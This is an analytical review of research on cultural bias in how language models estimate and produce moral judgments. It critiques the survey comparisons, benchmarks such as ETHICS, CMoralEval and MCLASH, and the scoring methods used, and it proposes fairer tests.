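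*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated how the average person in each country would respond to the same statements. The researchers asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers, so much of that total is repetition. Any claim about kinds of country depends on only 48 countries.

To measure how far off a model was about a country, the researchers used Euclidean distance:

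D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Each m is the model's estimate for one of the six foundations, and each h is the human average. If the estimates are all 0.3 too high or all 0.3 too low, D is √(6 × 0.09), or about 0.73. Readers therefore need the six separate differences to tell the direction of the errors.

The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate Care and Authority in Western countries and to underestimate Equality and Purity almost everywhere. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract about the same research, concludes that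 the models reflect Western values more accurately and stereotype others, especially in the Middle East.

The researchers compare this to people's habit of crediting their own group with more good qualities than outsiders. But a model that had no view of particular countries could make similar errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that overall moral concern averages 4.0 in Nigeria and 3.4 in Canada, and the model answers 3.7 for both. It will underestimate Nigerians' moral concern by 0.3 and overestimate Canadians' by the same amount, without having learned anything unfavourable about Nigeria. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, raises the related possibility that models average across human values instead of representing them.

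These explanations call for different remedies, and the order of the estimates would help distinguish them. A model that understates real differences should still rank Nigeria above Canada if it has any relevant knowledge, or place them level if it has none. A model biased against Nigerians should rank Nigeria below Canada. Asking the model for its own ratings would also help, by showing whether its estimates for unfamiliar countries shift towards those ratings.

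The pattern also appeared in several follow-up tests. The researchers found similar distortions in Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. They collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, but the models still underestimated non-Western values. They also tested a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. In data from 63 countries, the models' estimates for non-Western populations were again very inaccurate. A fault in one questionnaire is therefore unlikely to explain all the distortions, though people in some countries may choose high ratings more readily on any questionnaire.

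### One set of questions in dozens of languages

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini's own answers to 13 questions that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study word identically. Each question names an action, such as cheating on taxes, abortion or political violence, and the respondent rates it from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The OpenAI model answered every question ten times in each language the surveys used, and the researchers averaged the ten answers.

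This gave them up to 13 scores per language. They then calculated each country's scores by weighting each language by its share of the country's questionnaires. For Canada, for instance, English has a weight of 77 per cent and French 23 per cent.

Their measure of the moral distance between two countries, a and b, is

d(a, b) = √[(1/n) Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²]

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the countries' average ratings of action i, and n is the number of actions rated in both. They calculated the distance once from the surveys and once from the model's answers, and subtracted the model's distance from the survey's. A positive result means that the countries are closer together in the model's answers than in reality.

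Suppose people in two countries rate divorce at 8 and 4, abortion at 6 and 3, and tax cheating at 2 and 2. The squared differences are 16, 9 and 0, their average is 8.33, and the distance is the square root of that average, 2.9. If the model's answers in the two languages are 7 and 6, 5 and 4, and 1 and 1, the distance is 0.8. The model's answers vary with the language, but the distance between them is less than a third of the distance between the populations.

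Vicario and colleagues found a similar pattern on a large scale. GPT-4o-mini's answers differed considerably between languages, though the languages with similar answers did not form recognisable families. Its answers matched the surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Many WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances among WEIRD countries, and among the other countries, were about the same as in the surveys or slightly larger, except between countries that share a language.

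Part of the convergence comes from the method, because all speakers of a language receive the same score. Twelve Latin American countries and territories used only Spanish questionnaires, and seven Arab countries used only Arabic ones, so the model gives Egypt and Lebanon the same score. Shared languages also reduce the measured distance between WEIRD countries and others. In Kenya, 86 per cent of the questionnaires were in English, so the model's distance between Kenya and Australia can be only 14 per cent of its distance between Swahili and English. Brazil and Portugal have identical scores. Leaving out pairs of countries with a common language would show how much of the convergence remains.

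The results also depended on the subject:

| Subject | What GPT-4o-mini did |
|---|---|
| Benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Condemned them in almost every language, more strongly than people do |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Gave answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries |
| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Gave mixed results in WEIRD countries and tended to be more accepting elsewhere |
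| Political violence | Was generally more accepting than people are, and varied more between countries |

Sexual and medical questions account for most of the convergence between WEIRD and other countries. Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the model is stricter or more permissive on these questions than people outside the WEIRD countries. They describe it as stricter in their results, but in their discussion they place its answers in the range of WEIRD populations, who are more accepting. The model being more permissive seems likelier, because the clustering of its answers with those of WEIRD populations is their main finding.

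The strictness about fraud and bribery shows no such cultural slant. Post-training could be the cause, since developers have good reason to stop a model from excusing tax evasion. The result for political violence comes from a single question. Vicario and colleagues suggest that it depends on how severe an act the phrase "political violence" brings to mind, and translation could easily change that.

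The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because models of its generation were among the most widely used when chatbots first spread. It dates from 2024, so the findings describe advice many people have already received, but current models may behave differently.

### Knowing about countries or knowing about topics

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared about 20 models with two surveys: the World Values Survey's 19 questions on what can be justified, with answers from 55 countries, and eight questions that the Pew Research Center asked in 39 countries in 2013.

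For most models, the researchers used a method adapted from *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023). They compared the probability a model assigned to a sentence such as "In Morocco, divorce is always justifiable" with the probability it assigned to the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". They repeated this with four other pairs, including "right" and "wrong", and averaged the differences in log probability. They then rescaled each model's results to run from −1 to 1.

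OpenAI's interface does not provide the probabilities this method needs, so GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave ratings from −1 to 1 directly. The table shows the correlation between some of the models' scores and the surveys, where 1 means perfect agreement in the pattern and 0 means none.

| Model | Parameters | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | 0.21 | 0.16 |
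| GPT-2, large | 774 million | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Gemma-2 (instruction-tuned) | 9 billion | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama-3.3 (instruction-tuned) | 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Qwen | 72 billion | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not published | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Larger models do not always agree more closely with the surveys. The smallest GPT-2 did better than Llama-2, which has about 600 times as many parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues think that instruction tuning (post-training on examples of instructions and answers) can help. Gemma's result fits that view, but Llama-3.3 also had instruction tuning and its scores were close to zero. The fairest test would compare one model before and after tuning. Bloom and its tuned relative BloomZ could have provided a rough version, but they differ greatly in size, and Bloom has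 a result only for the World Values Survey and BloomZ only for Pew.

Llama-2's strongly negative scores suggest a problem with the measurement. A model with no information about moral attitudes should score near 0. To score −0.60, a model has to assign relatively higher probability to the disapproving sentence for the combinations of country and topic where people are more approving. It seems unlikely that Llama-2 learned the opposite of people's moral attitudes, so the probabilities may reflect something else, such as how often people bother to write that an obviously wrong thing is wrong. GPT-4o's higher scores may be partly due to the more direct question, and the researchers warn against comparing the two groups of models.

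Even a high correlation can be misleading, because it combines differences between countries with differences between topics. People nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. The next table shows made-up survey results for two countries, along with a model's answers, which are identical for both.

| Topic | Country A | Country B | Model, for either country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
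| Drinking alcohol | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Divorce | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Mohammadi and colleagues and Vicario and colleagues calculated their country results by correlating the model's answers with the survey's across topics within each country. A model that gives the same answers for countries A and B can still have correlations of 0.99 and 0.94 with their surveys. To isolate knowledge of cultures, a researcher should take one topic, such as drinking, and test whether the model's scores rise and fall with the survey's from country to country.

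With that limitation, the regional results were uneven. Mohammadi and colleagues found no model that did well everywhere on the Pew questions, but Falcon-40B matched opinion closely in parts of the Middle East, the region that GPT models stereotyped most in Zewail's study. The topics with the largest errors included political violence, suicide, stealing and bribery. Vicario and colleagues observe that people's answers on political violence hardly differ between countries. Ignorance of foreign cultures is therefore a poor explanation for the errors on that topic. Rescaling may cause them, since it can leave a model's scores well short of the extreme where nearly all the human answers lie.

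The survey scores may also contain errors. The World Values Survey uses a scale of 1 to 10, but Mohammadi and colleagues recoded missing answers as 0 before averaging. Their description suggests that the zeros were included in the averages. If so, a country where a tenth of people did not answer and the rest averaged 5 would score 4.5 and seem stricter than it is.

Earlier work suggests that training can supply some of the knowledge that models lack about moral norms in other cultures. Ramezani and Xu found that English-language models predicted norms around the world less accurately than the norms of English speakers. Further training on survey data improved predictions across countries but made those for English speakers less accurate. A model trained this way may have learned the survey results without learning why people hold those views.

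### From a country to a tradition

A model that matched China's survey averages exactly might still be unable to reason as a Confucian. None of the 13 questions Vicario and colleagues used is about what children owe their parents, how to correct a superior or what rituals are for. People in China also disagree about Confucius, as the philosophers' dispute over the stolen sheep shows, and many have views on divorce or taxes that owe more to law, religion or personal experience than to Confucius. It is also unclear whether the average for China, Japan or South Korea would represent the tradition. Vicario and colleagues used the same Mandarin model answers for China, Taiwan and Macao, although the three have had very different governments and schools.

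The match is no better for ubuntu, a Nguni word. The only Nguni language in the study is Ndebele, which makes up 8 per cent of Zimbabwe's score, and South Africa is not included. Nigeria's average covers speakers of English, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, with large Muslim and Christian populations, so an error about Nigerians is weak evidence of an error about ubuntu. No country corresponds to care ethics. The Care foundation is also different from care ethics, so a model's overestimate of it among Americans is little evidence of how well the model understands Noddings.

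National averages also hide disagreement. If half of a country rates abortion at 1 and the other half at 10, a model that always answers 5.5 will match the average and have no measured error, even though nobody holds that view. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) argues that finer cultural categories give more information than broad ones. It uses cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that infers whether people share a set of beliefs from how far their answers agree.

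A researcher interested in Confucian ethics could group survey respondents by their commitment to filial duty instead of by nationality, then ask a model to predict the answers of the strongly and weakly committed groups within each of China, South Korea and Taiwan. If the model predicted the same answers for both groups, it would have learned at most a national stereotype. Accurate predictions would show that it could describe these people's beliefs, but not that it could reason from them.

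A prompt's language is also an unreliable indicator of culture. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or a classroom in Ohio, and it doesn't specify which population the model should answer for. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave four models a moral foundations questionnaire in eight languages to test whether they reflect local values or impose norms rooted in English. An answer in Arabic that resembles American opinion could have several causes. The model may not have learned Arab opinion, it may have learned it but not treat the language as a request for it, or post-training may have taught it to give everybody the same answer. Zewail and colleagues' tests in local languages are more informative here because they named the population. The models' failure on those tests suggests that they either hadn't learned that population's opinions or had a tendency not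 to express them.

### Testing the effect of training data by country

For some purposes, the country is the right unit of comparison. A pollster considering replacing Moroccan respondents with GPT-4o needs to know whether it can estimate the Moroccan average, and the evidence suggests that it can't do so reliably. A mismatch between a model's own answers and local opinion can also matter to users. Dolan gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that puts individual boundaries ahead of family loyalty when advising people in East Asia. That advice could be poor even if the user has never thought of family loyalty as Confucian. Matching local opinion doesn't guarantee good advice, though, because a majority can be wrong.

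National surveys could also help test whether scarce training text makes models worse at moral questions. Atari attributes the errors to cultural biases in the training data and to the way developers make chatbots "appropriate". His team found that the models may estimate values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press could produce more text, or franker text, about what people think. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and have more people online, and press freedom is only an indirect measure of a model's training text.

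A more direct study would use a model with open training data, such as OLMo. Researchers could count the documents about each of the 48 countries, as Li and colleagues did for food and clothing, and compare the counts with the model's errors about those countries' values. With 48 countries, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, a much better chance than with six traditions. They would have to allow for income and internet access.

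## Cultural bias in the tests and in the scoring

A model may do badly on a moral test because it has learned too little or because the test favours one culture's way of thinking. Bias can enter when researchers choose the theories, collect the cases, decide which answers are right, translate the test, score the results or explain them.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 49 organise their cases around a theory or conceptual framework, nearly always a Western one. The exceptions include the Chinese benchmark CMoralEval and a study based on ancient Sanskrit tales.

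Many of the datasets also reuse material from the same earlier ones. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues examined 45 of them in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* and found that 27 are linked by reused items or examples. Most of these go back to ETHICS, Scruples or Social-Chem-101, whose makers relied heavily on Reddit and on paid online workers. Reddit's users are mostly young men in North America. Agreement among ten benchmarks built from these collections is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent tests. Clausen and colleagues read only papers in English, so they may have missed independent datasets described in other languages.

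### What the ETHICS items measure

Dan Hendrycks and others released the ETHICS dataset in 2020, and researchers still use it. Paid English-speaking workers in North America and Britain wrote its items on deontology, utilitarianism, virtue and justice. Nine later datasets in Clausen and colleagues' survey build on it. One is MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for models. OpenAI released a human-translated version of MMLU in 2024, but its moral questions still concern US moral standards in 2020. Global-MMLU, from 2025, took ten of its 14 human-translated languages from OpenAI's version. A model tested in another language can therefore lose marks for not judging as an American would.

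*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) argues that the items in the ETHICS benchmark do not test the theories they are named after. The deontology items test whether a model understands moral rules, the utilitarian items whether it can tell which of two situations is more pleasant, and the virtue items whether it can tell if someone shows a trait. But every major theory has a place for rules, pleasure and character, and the theories differ over which of these is basic.

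Suppose a test item is about whether someone who promised to return a book may keep it because she hasn't finished reading it. A rule utilitarian says no because people are better off when everyone keeps promises. A Kantian says no because not everyone could adopt a policy of breaking promises whenever it is convenient. The answer "no" shows that a model has learned the rule, but not which of these reasons it would give. The "deontology probe" that Xu and colleagues trained on ETHICS has the same limitation.

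Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three parts named after a theory. They disagreed with the official label on 19 per cent of the utilitarian prompts, though with a sample of 100 the true rate could be between about 12 and 28 per cent. They thought that 17 per cent of the utilitarian prompts lacked context. In the deontology part, 8 per cent lacked context, and a model could answer 18 per cent just by knowing what is physically impossible. The new labels are not a perfect standard either, because the researchers' training in academic philosophy gives them no special authority on which of two scenarios is more pleasant.

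As a better starting point, they recommend the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose designers checked that it works outside WEIRD countries. It would improve comparisons between models and people, but would not show whether a model can reason as a Kantian or a Confucian.

The two researchers also doubt that people who act well do so by applying a theory. Philosophers have long worried that someone moved only by moral considerations would make a poor friend. Care ethicists share this worry, so a test that treats every good answer as the application of a principle puts their view at a disadvantage.

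### The same categories in Japanese

*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS with 77,896 examples. Workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site wrote them in Japanese, so the dataset avoids translation problems. In one example, someone throws a stone into the offering box at a shrine.

The cases are Japanese, but Takeshita and Rzepka kept the categories of the English original. The deontology part includes a section on roles, where the model must judge, for instance, whether an exam invigilator ought to sing during the exam. They class such duties as deontological because the duties depend on who is acting. A Confucian would put the duties of roles at the centre of ethics, but the test counts good answers about them towards a model's deontology score.

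Three or four other workers checked each label. Takeshita and Rzepka measured agreement among the workers with kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 overall and 0.78 for duties attached to roles, but only 0.18 for utilitarianism. The researchers attribute the low agreement on utilitarianism to workers relying on their own ideas of well-being. In one utilitarian example, workers had to compare dry air that dries the bedding with dry air that makes someone thirsty.

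A low kappa does not always mean frequent disagreement, however. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which two people agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the checkers divided their answers evenly between two options, pₑ would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.18 would mean that they agreed 59 per cent of the time. If they approved 90 per cent of the labels, pₑ would be 0.82, and the same kappa would mean 85 per cent agreement. The raw agreement rate would show which situation is closer to the truth. Takeshita and Rzepka dropped the examples on which the checkers were split, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the questions on which Japanese people disagree.

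The scoring also distorts comparisons between the categories. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.93 on utilitarianism and 0.45 on virtue ethics, but most of this gap comes from the scoring rule. Each utilitarian example counts separately, whereas a model gets credit for a virtue example only if it judges all five related sentences correctly. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, a score of 0.45 would mean it judged about 85 per cent of the individual sentences correctly (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Its score of 0.88 on the duties of roles, where the sentences come in fours, would correspond to about 97 per cent.

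In another example, someone sings the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony. The workers judged this unacceptable but GPT-4o accepted it, which Takeshita and Rzepka take as a sign that the model lacks a nuanced grasp of Japanese norms. Clausen and colleagues would probably call it a question of etiquette, which they separate from morality, and they criticise ETHICS for mixing the two. That separation is a theoretical choice. For a Confucian, ritual propriety (*li*) is part of being a good person, and conduct at a ceremony is a central case of it. Removing every item about etiquette would therefore remove some bad questions but also some of the best material for testing *li*.

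### Chinese cases and Chinese authorities

*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) contains 30,388 multiple-choice questions built from Chinese sources. Most of the cases come from 833 episodes of a programme about moral issues on the state broadcaster CCTV, and the rest from academic papers and newspapers such as the *People's Daily*. To decide which answers are wrong, the researchers drew up five principles: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. A model can therefore lose marks for choosing an answer that neglects duties to parents, which have no category of their own in ETHICS.

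But these sources are not neutral about Chinese morality. The state or the Communist Party runs the broadcaster and the main newspapers, and Clausen and colleagues note that the benchmark relies on the Party's concept of civic morality alongside Confucianism. The principle of innovation, for instance, sounds more like economic policy than like the *Analects*, in which Confucius says he transmits and does not innovate (7.1). A Buddhist, a feminist or an independent Confucian scholar in China might have chosen different cases and answers. The Chinese Value Rule Corpus, also developed in China, needs the same scrutiny of who decided which rules count as Chinese values.

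Foreign influence also remains. ChatGPT 3.5 helped draft the scenes and answer options, which 15 students and three experts then checked. The researchers borrowed the idea of a "rule of thumb", a short judgement of an action, from Social-Chem-101.

The scoring rule limits what the benchmark can test. It counts any act that breaches one of the five principles as wrong, and each question has exactly one right option. This works when a principle conflicts with a lesser rule. In the researchers' example, a food delivery rider who stops to save a drowning person breaks the rule about delivering on time but none of the principles, so he does nothing wrong.

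A rule that makes an act wrong if it breaches any principle does not work when two principles conflict. In the Analects story of a father who steals a sheep, the son breaches filial piety if he reports his father. If he covers up the theft, he breaches goodness, at least according to Confucius's critics. The rule would make both acts wrong, so a question that offered only these two would have no right answer. Quiet remonstration might satisfy both principles, but specialists disagree about whether Confucius had that in mind.

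### Moving a dilemma to another country

Translating English cases takes less work than collecting new ones, but Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *MET* that a story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's remains American in any language. For their benchmark MCLASH, they had the Chinese model Qwen3-32B adapt 345 long English dilemmas for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Amazon might become the Korean company Naver, for example. Native speakers then revised the stories using a checklist that covered food, institutions, gestures, proverbs and currency.

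Lee and colleagues support the case for adaptation mainly with examples. Comparing the same models' results on translated and adapted versions of each dilemma would be more direct evidence, but the number of dilemmas they discarded is informative. They dropped cases that were irrelevant to the culture or that the model had adapted badly. Of the 345 English dilemmas, 264 have a Chinese version, 277 a Hindi one and 330 a Malay one. Simply translating the dilemmas would have kept all of them, including the nearly one quarter that had no usable Chinese version.

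Adaptation still leaves the choice of problems to the people who wrote the originals. In one dilemma, Oregon's ethics commission reprimanded a fire chief who thought he could take home some of the wood from trees that off-duty firefighters had cut down. The model must preserve the values at stake when it adapts a dilemma, so a Hindi version would have a different official but the same conflict between strict rules for public servants and forgiveness for an honest mistake. Adaptation will not add a dilemma that hardly ever arises in Oregon, such as whether an eldest son may refuse to perform his father's funeral rites.

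The scoring has a clear advantage over a single list of right answers because the researchers never have to decide whose values are correct. Each situation comes with descriptions of characters, and the model has to judge from a character's point of view. For example, if a character values both strict public ethics and forgiveness for honest mistakes, the right answer to whether she would accept punishing the fire chief is "ambiguous".

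They also tested a prompting method in which the model chooses relevant "grounds" from a list of 37 and reasons from them. The list includes care ethics, deontology and contractarianism, but not Confucian ethics or ubuntu. Prompting alone barely changed Qwen3-4B's average score on MCLASH. Three small models improved by an average of 3.7 F1 points after further training on how to use the grounds.

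The researchers' explanation of the results is a good example of bias in interpretation. Contractarianism was among the most helpful grounds in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with a Confucian view of obligations as contracts within relationships. But MoReBench defines contractarianism as a bargain between self-interested people, which is nearly the opposite of what a Confucian child owes a parent. Because the list has no Confucian entry, a Confucian influence could only appear under another ground, where a gain could also be due to chance. With 222 combinations of ground and language, a few large gains would be unsurprising even if culture made no difference.

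Another of their experiments is evidence against the cultural explanation. Training a model on Chinese raised its Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered its Chinese score by 0.4. Training on either Korean or Hindi raised the score in the other by 2.1 points, though these two languages share word order more than culture. A fairer test would be to predict in advance which grounds should help in which language.

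### Grading models on Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages. People at Stages 1 and 2 think about punishment and self-interest, those at Stages 3 and 4 about other people's expectations and the rules of society, and those at Stages 5 and 6 about social contracts and universal principles. He based the scale on interviews with boys. Gilligan objected that it placed reasoning about relationships, which she thought more common among women, at Stage 3, well below abstract reasoning about rights.

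Psychologists tested the claim about women and mostly found small differences. Lawrence Walker concluded in a 1984 review that men and women seldom differed in stage. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde found that women appealed slightly more to care and men slightly more to justice. These findings are evidence against the idea that the scale puts most women at a disadvantage, but they do not address Gilligan's other complaint, that the scale ranks one kind of reasoning below another, whoever uses it. Clausen and colleagues repeat this complaint and add that a theory meant to describe development should not treat its last stage as the best.

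Researchers still use the scale to assess language models. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including one about stolen food, and had other models assign each of more than 600 answers to a stage.

| Stage | Models' answers (%) | Typical for people (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 55 | 15 |
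| 6 | 31 | 5 |

Kasat and colleagues suspect that post-training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They call this "moral ventriloquism". Their figures for humans are rough. One source they cite for these figures, the Moral Machine experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages.

If the son in the sheep case says he is staying with his father because his father has nobody else, a strict scorer would put that answer at Stage 3, whereas an appeal to the dignity of all persons might reach Stage 6. The small number of Stage 3 answers could therefore mean that models seldom reason as care ethicists do, or that the judges gave more weight to a passing mention of dignity than to the father's needs. A developer who trained a model to pay closer attention to relationships could see the model's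 score fall and conclude that it had become worse when it had improved.

The judges were versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, which had received the same general kind of post-training as most of the models they scored. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may respond to polished moral language. They also concede that the highest stages resemble what developers train models to produce, which makes the argument partly circular.

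Kasat and colleagues defend their scores mainly by noting that three different judges gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47. But judges can have similar averages and still disagree about individual answers. If one judge gives two answers a 5 and a 6 and another gives them a 6 and a 5, their averages match even though they disagree about both answers. Even perfect agreement could come from a shared bias. Kasat and colleagues also argue that inflated scores could not explain why models reached nearly the same stage on all six dilemmas, but a judge that gave a 5 or a 6 to almost any fluent answer would produce that pattern too.

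As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that presumably had less training in moral language. They report that it used fewer moral words and reached lower stages than general-purpose models, but its average in their table is 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the similarly sized Qwen3-32B's 5.00. Human scorers, whom the researchers recommend for future work, would be a better check, particularly if some were care ethicists.

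### Dictionaries, judges and verdicts

Scoring with lists of moral words avoids relying on another model's judgement, but the lists have their own biases. Yu and colleagues explain in the CMoralEval paper that a small group of experts compiled an early English list for Moral Foundations Theory. The list missed principles that matter to the general public and did not account for words that can belong to different foundations in different contexts. A later version drew on a larger crowd of annotators.

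Translation can also change how a sentence is scored. English has no everyday word for *xiao*, so a translator might render the same Chinese sentence with "duty to his parents" or "caring for his parents". The first would probably count towards Authority and the second towards Care.

When models write and score the tests, a model may do well because it resembles the one that wrote them. Qwen3-32B adapted the MCLASH cases and generated the training examples for MET, and two of the three models tested also belong to the Qwen3 family. There is no sign that this gave the Qwen models an advantage, since they improved by 4.0 and 3.3 points and Google's Gemma model improved by 3.8.

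Researchers could test judges for bias towards a tradition in a similar way. They could ask specialists to write strong and weak answers within several traditions, then check whether the judge ranks them as the specialists do. The weak Confucian answers should be full of words like "harmony", and some of the strong ones should contain no such words, to show whether the judge is only responding to vocabulary.

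Most evaluations do not score reasons. Of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, 68 collect verdicts from models, 52 compare those verdicts with a reference answer, and only 27 assess the quality of the reasoning. None tests whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict. Since the traditions often recommend the same conduct for different reasons, a verdict alone is usually not enough to tell the traditions apart.

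Majority-vote reference answers have a further problem, which philosophers of collective judgement have described in general terms. Suppose three annotators agree that the son should report the theft only if it needs a public remedy and he is the right person to seek one.

| Annotator | Needs a public remedy? | Is the son the right person? | Should he report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
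| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts both conditions, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that reasons correctly from the majority's premises will therefore be marked wrong. Snoswell and colleagues add that different ways of combining people's judgements give different results, and that there is no principled way to choose between them.

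The test format may disadvantage care ethics in particular. Nearly all the tests present a short story in which the writer has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. For Noddings, a large part of ethics is noticing what a particular person needs, which the writer has already done for the model.

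Only three of the 69 papers examined whether a model can recognise that it needs more information. A care ethicist who heard about the father who took a sheep would first ask why he took it. That question would count as a failure to answer in a single-turn test with two options.

### Three proposals for fairer tests

The most obvious remedy is to add Confucian ethics, ubuntu and care ethics to the existing benchmarks. This would allow the direct comparisons needed to assess the worry about scarce training text. But if developers paid online workers to write short items about harmony and labelled them Confucian, they would repeat the mistake in ETHICS. Specialists would have to write the cases and choose ones in which the traditions give different reasons. Snoswell and colleagues similarly call for collections of good moral reasoning under a range of theories, which developers could also use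 for training. Any list will still leave out some traditions, and the six considered here do not include Buddhist, Islamic or Hindu ethics.

Another proposal is to let communities write their own tests. Bilingual Filipino students helped write scenarios in English and Tagalog for EMoTES-3K, although the dataset also contains material from ETHICS. Local authors can include problems that would not occur to an outsider. But as CMoralEval shows, a country's most powerful institutions can easily end up speaking for everyone in it. Clausen and colleagues point to a better model in Arabic datasets on other subjects, whose makers recruited people from different regions who spoke different dialects, and documented who they were. Test makers could also publish how opinion was divided on each case instead of keeping only the majority's answer.

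A third approach is to test general competence without deciding which tradition is right. Clausen and colleagues favour measuring whether a model keeps its verdict when the wording changes, and whether it follows an ethical policy that the tester supplies. They cite a 2023 experiment by Abhinav Rao and others in which models became inconsistent when the policy conflicted with Western values. A consistency test can therefore reveal cultural bias even if the tester takes no position on the policies.

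Snoswell and colleagues propose a broader standard. They think a model should be reasonable in the way that people in a diverse society expect each other to be. It should give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes.

This standard depends more on particular traditions than it first appears to. Which cases count as similar depends on whether a tradition gives weight to relationships. The emphasis on reasons comes partly from John Rawls's account of cooperation between people who disagree, and partly from Scanlon's contractualist idea that people show respect by justifying themselves to one another. Noddings would not think less of a carer who responds well to her father but cannot explain herself to a stranger, yet that carer would do badly by this standard.

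The choice should depend on what the tester wants to know. Researchers need cases written by specialists in each tradition to find out whether models reason worse in the scarcer ones, but they need people from Manila to find out whether a chatbot gives useful advice there. Tests of general competence can supplement both, because a model that ignores many of the facts will give poor advice in any tradition.

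### Does this make every answer right?

If Confucians score the Confucian answers and Filipinos score the Filipino ones, a critic may object that an answer can then be wrong only by local standards. A community could write a test that gives full marks for telling a woman to obey a violent husband. Researchers who refuse to use that test must think some moral standard applies to every community, and the critic will ask why they don't simply apply that standard to all the models.

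Part of the reply is that testing whether a model understands a tradition does not mean endorsing it. A law school can examine its students on the Roman law of slavery without endorsing slavery. Similarly, in MCLASH a model can correctly identify what a character would accept without recommending it.

This does not help with a chatbot that gives advice, because the woman may act on what it tells her. Here the defender of pluralism has to claim that many moral questions, but not all, have several reasonable answers. Snoswell and colleagues hold that reasonable people disagree about most complex cases, but they allow that some extreme cases have a right answer. On this view, advising the woman to obey is wrong regardless of who wrote the test.

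Criticism can also come from inside a tradition. Xunzi ranked following what is right above following one's father, so a specialist could mark down an answer that demanded blind obedience by the tradition's own standards. Local agreement also doesn't settle what is right. Takeshita and Rzepka point out that even if a whole society's agreement could make an act right, the opinions of three or four annotators could not.

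Someone still has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a panel of liberal philosophers might exclude views that many Confucians hold. Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, but elsewhere they describe the question as untouched, so there is no settled method. Specialists from several traditions could mark the limits separately. If all of them reject a verdict, testers can treat it as wrong with some confidence. If only some reject it, as would probably happen with the verdict that the son should hide his father's theft, testers should report who rejected it and why.
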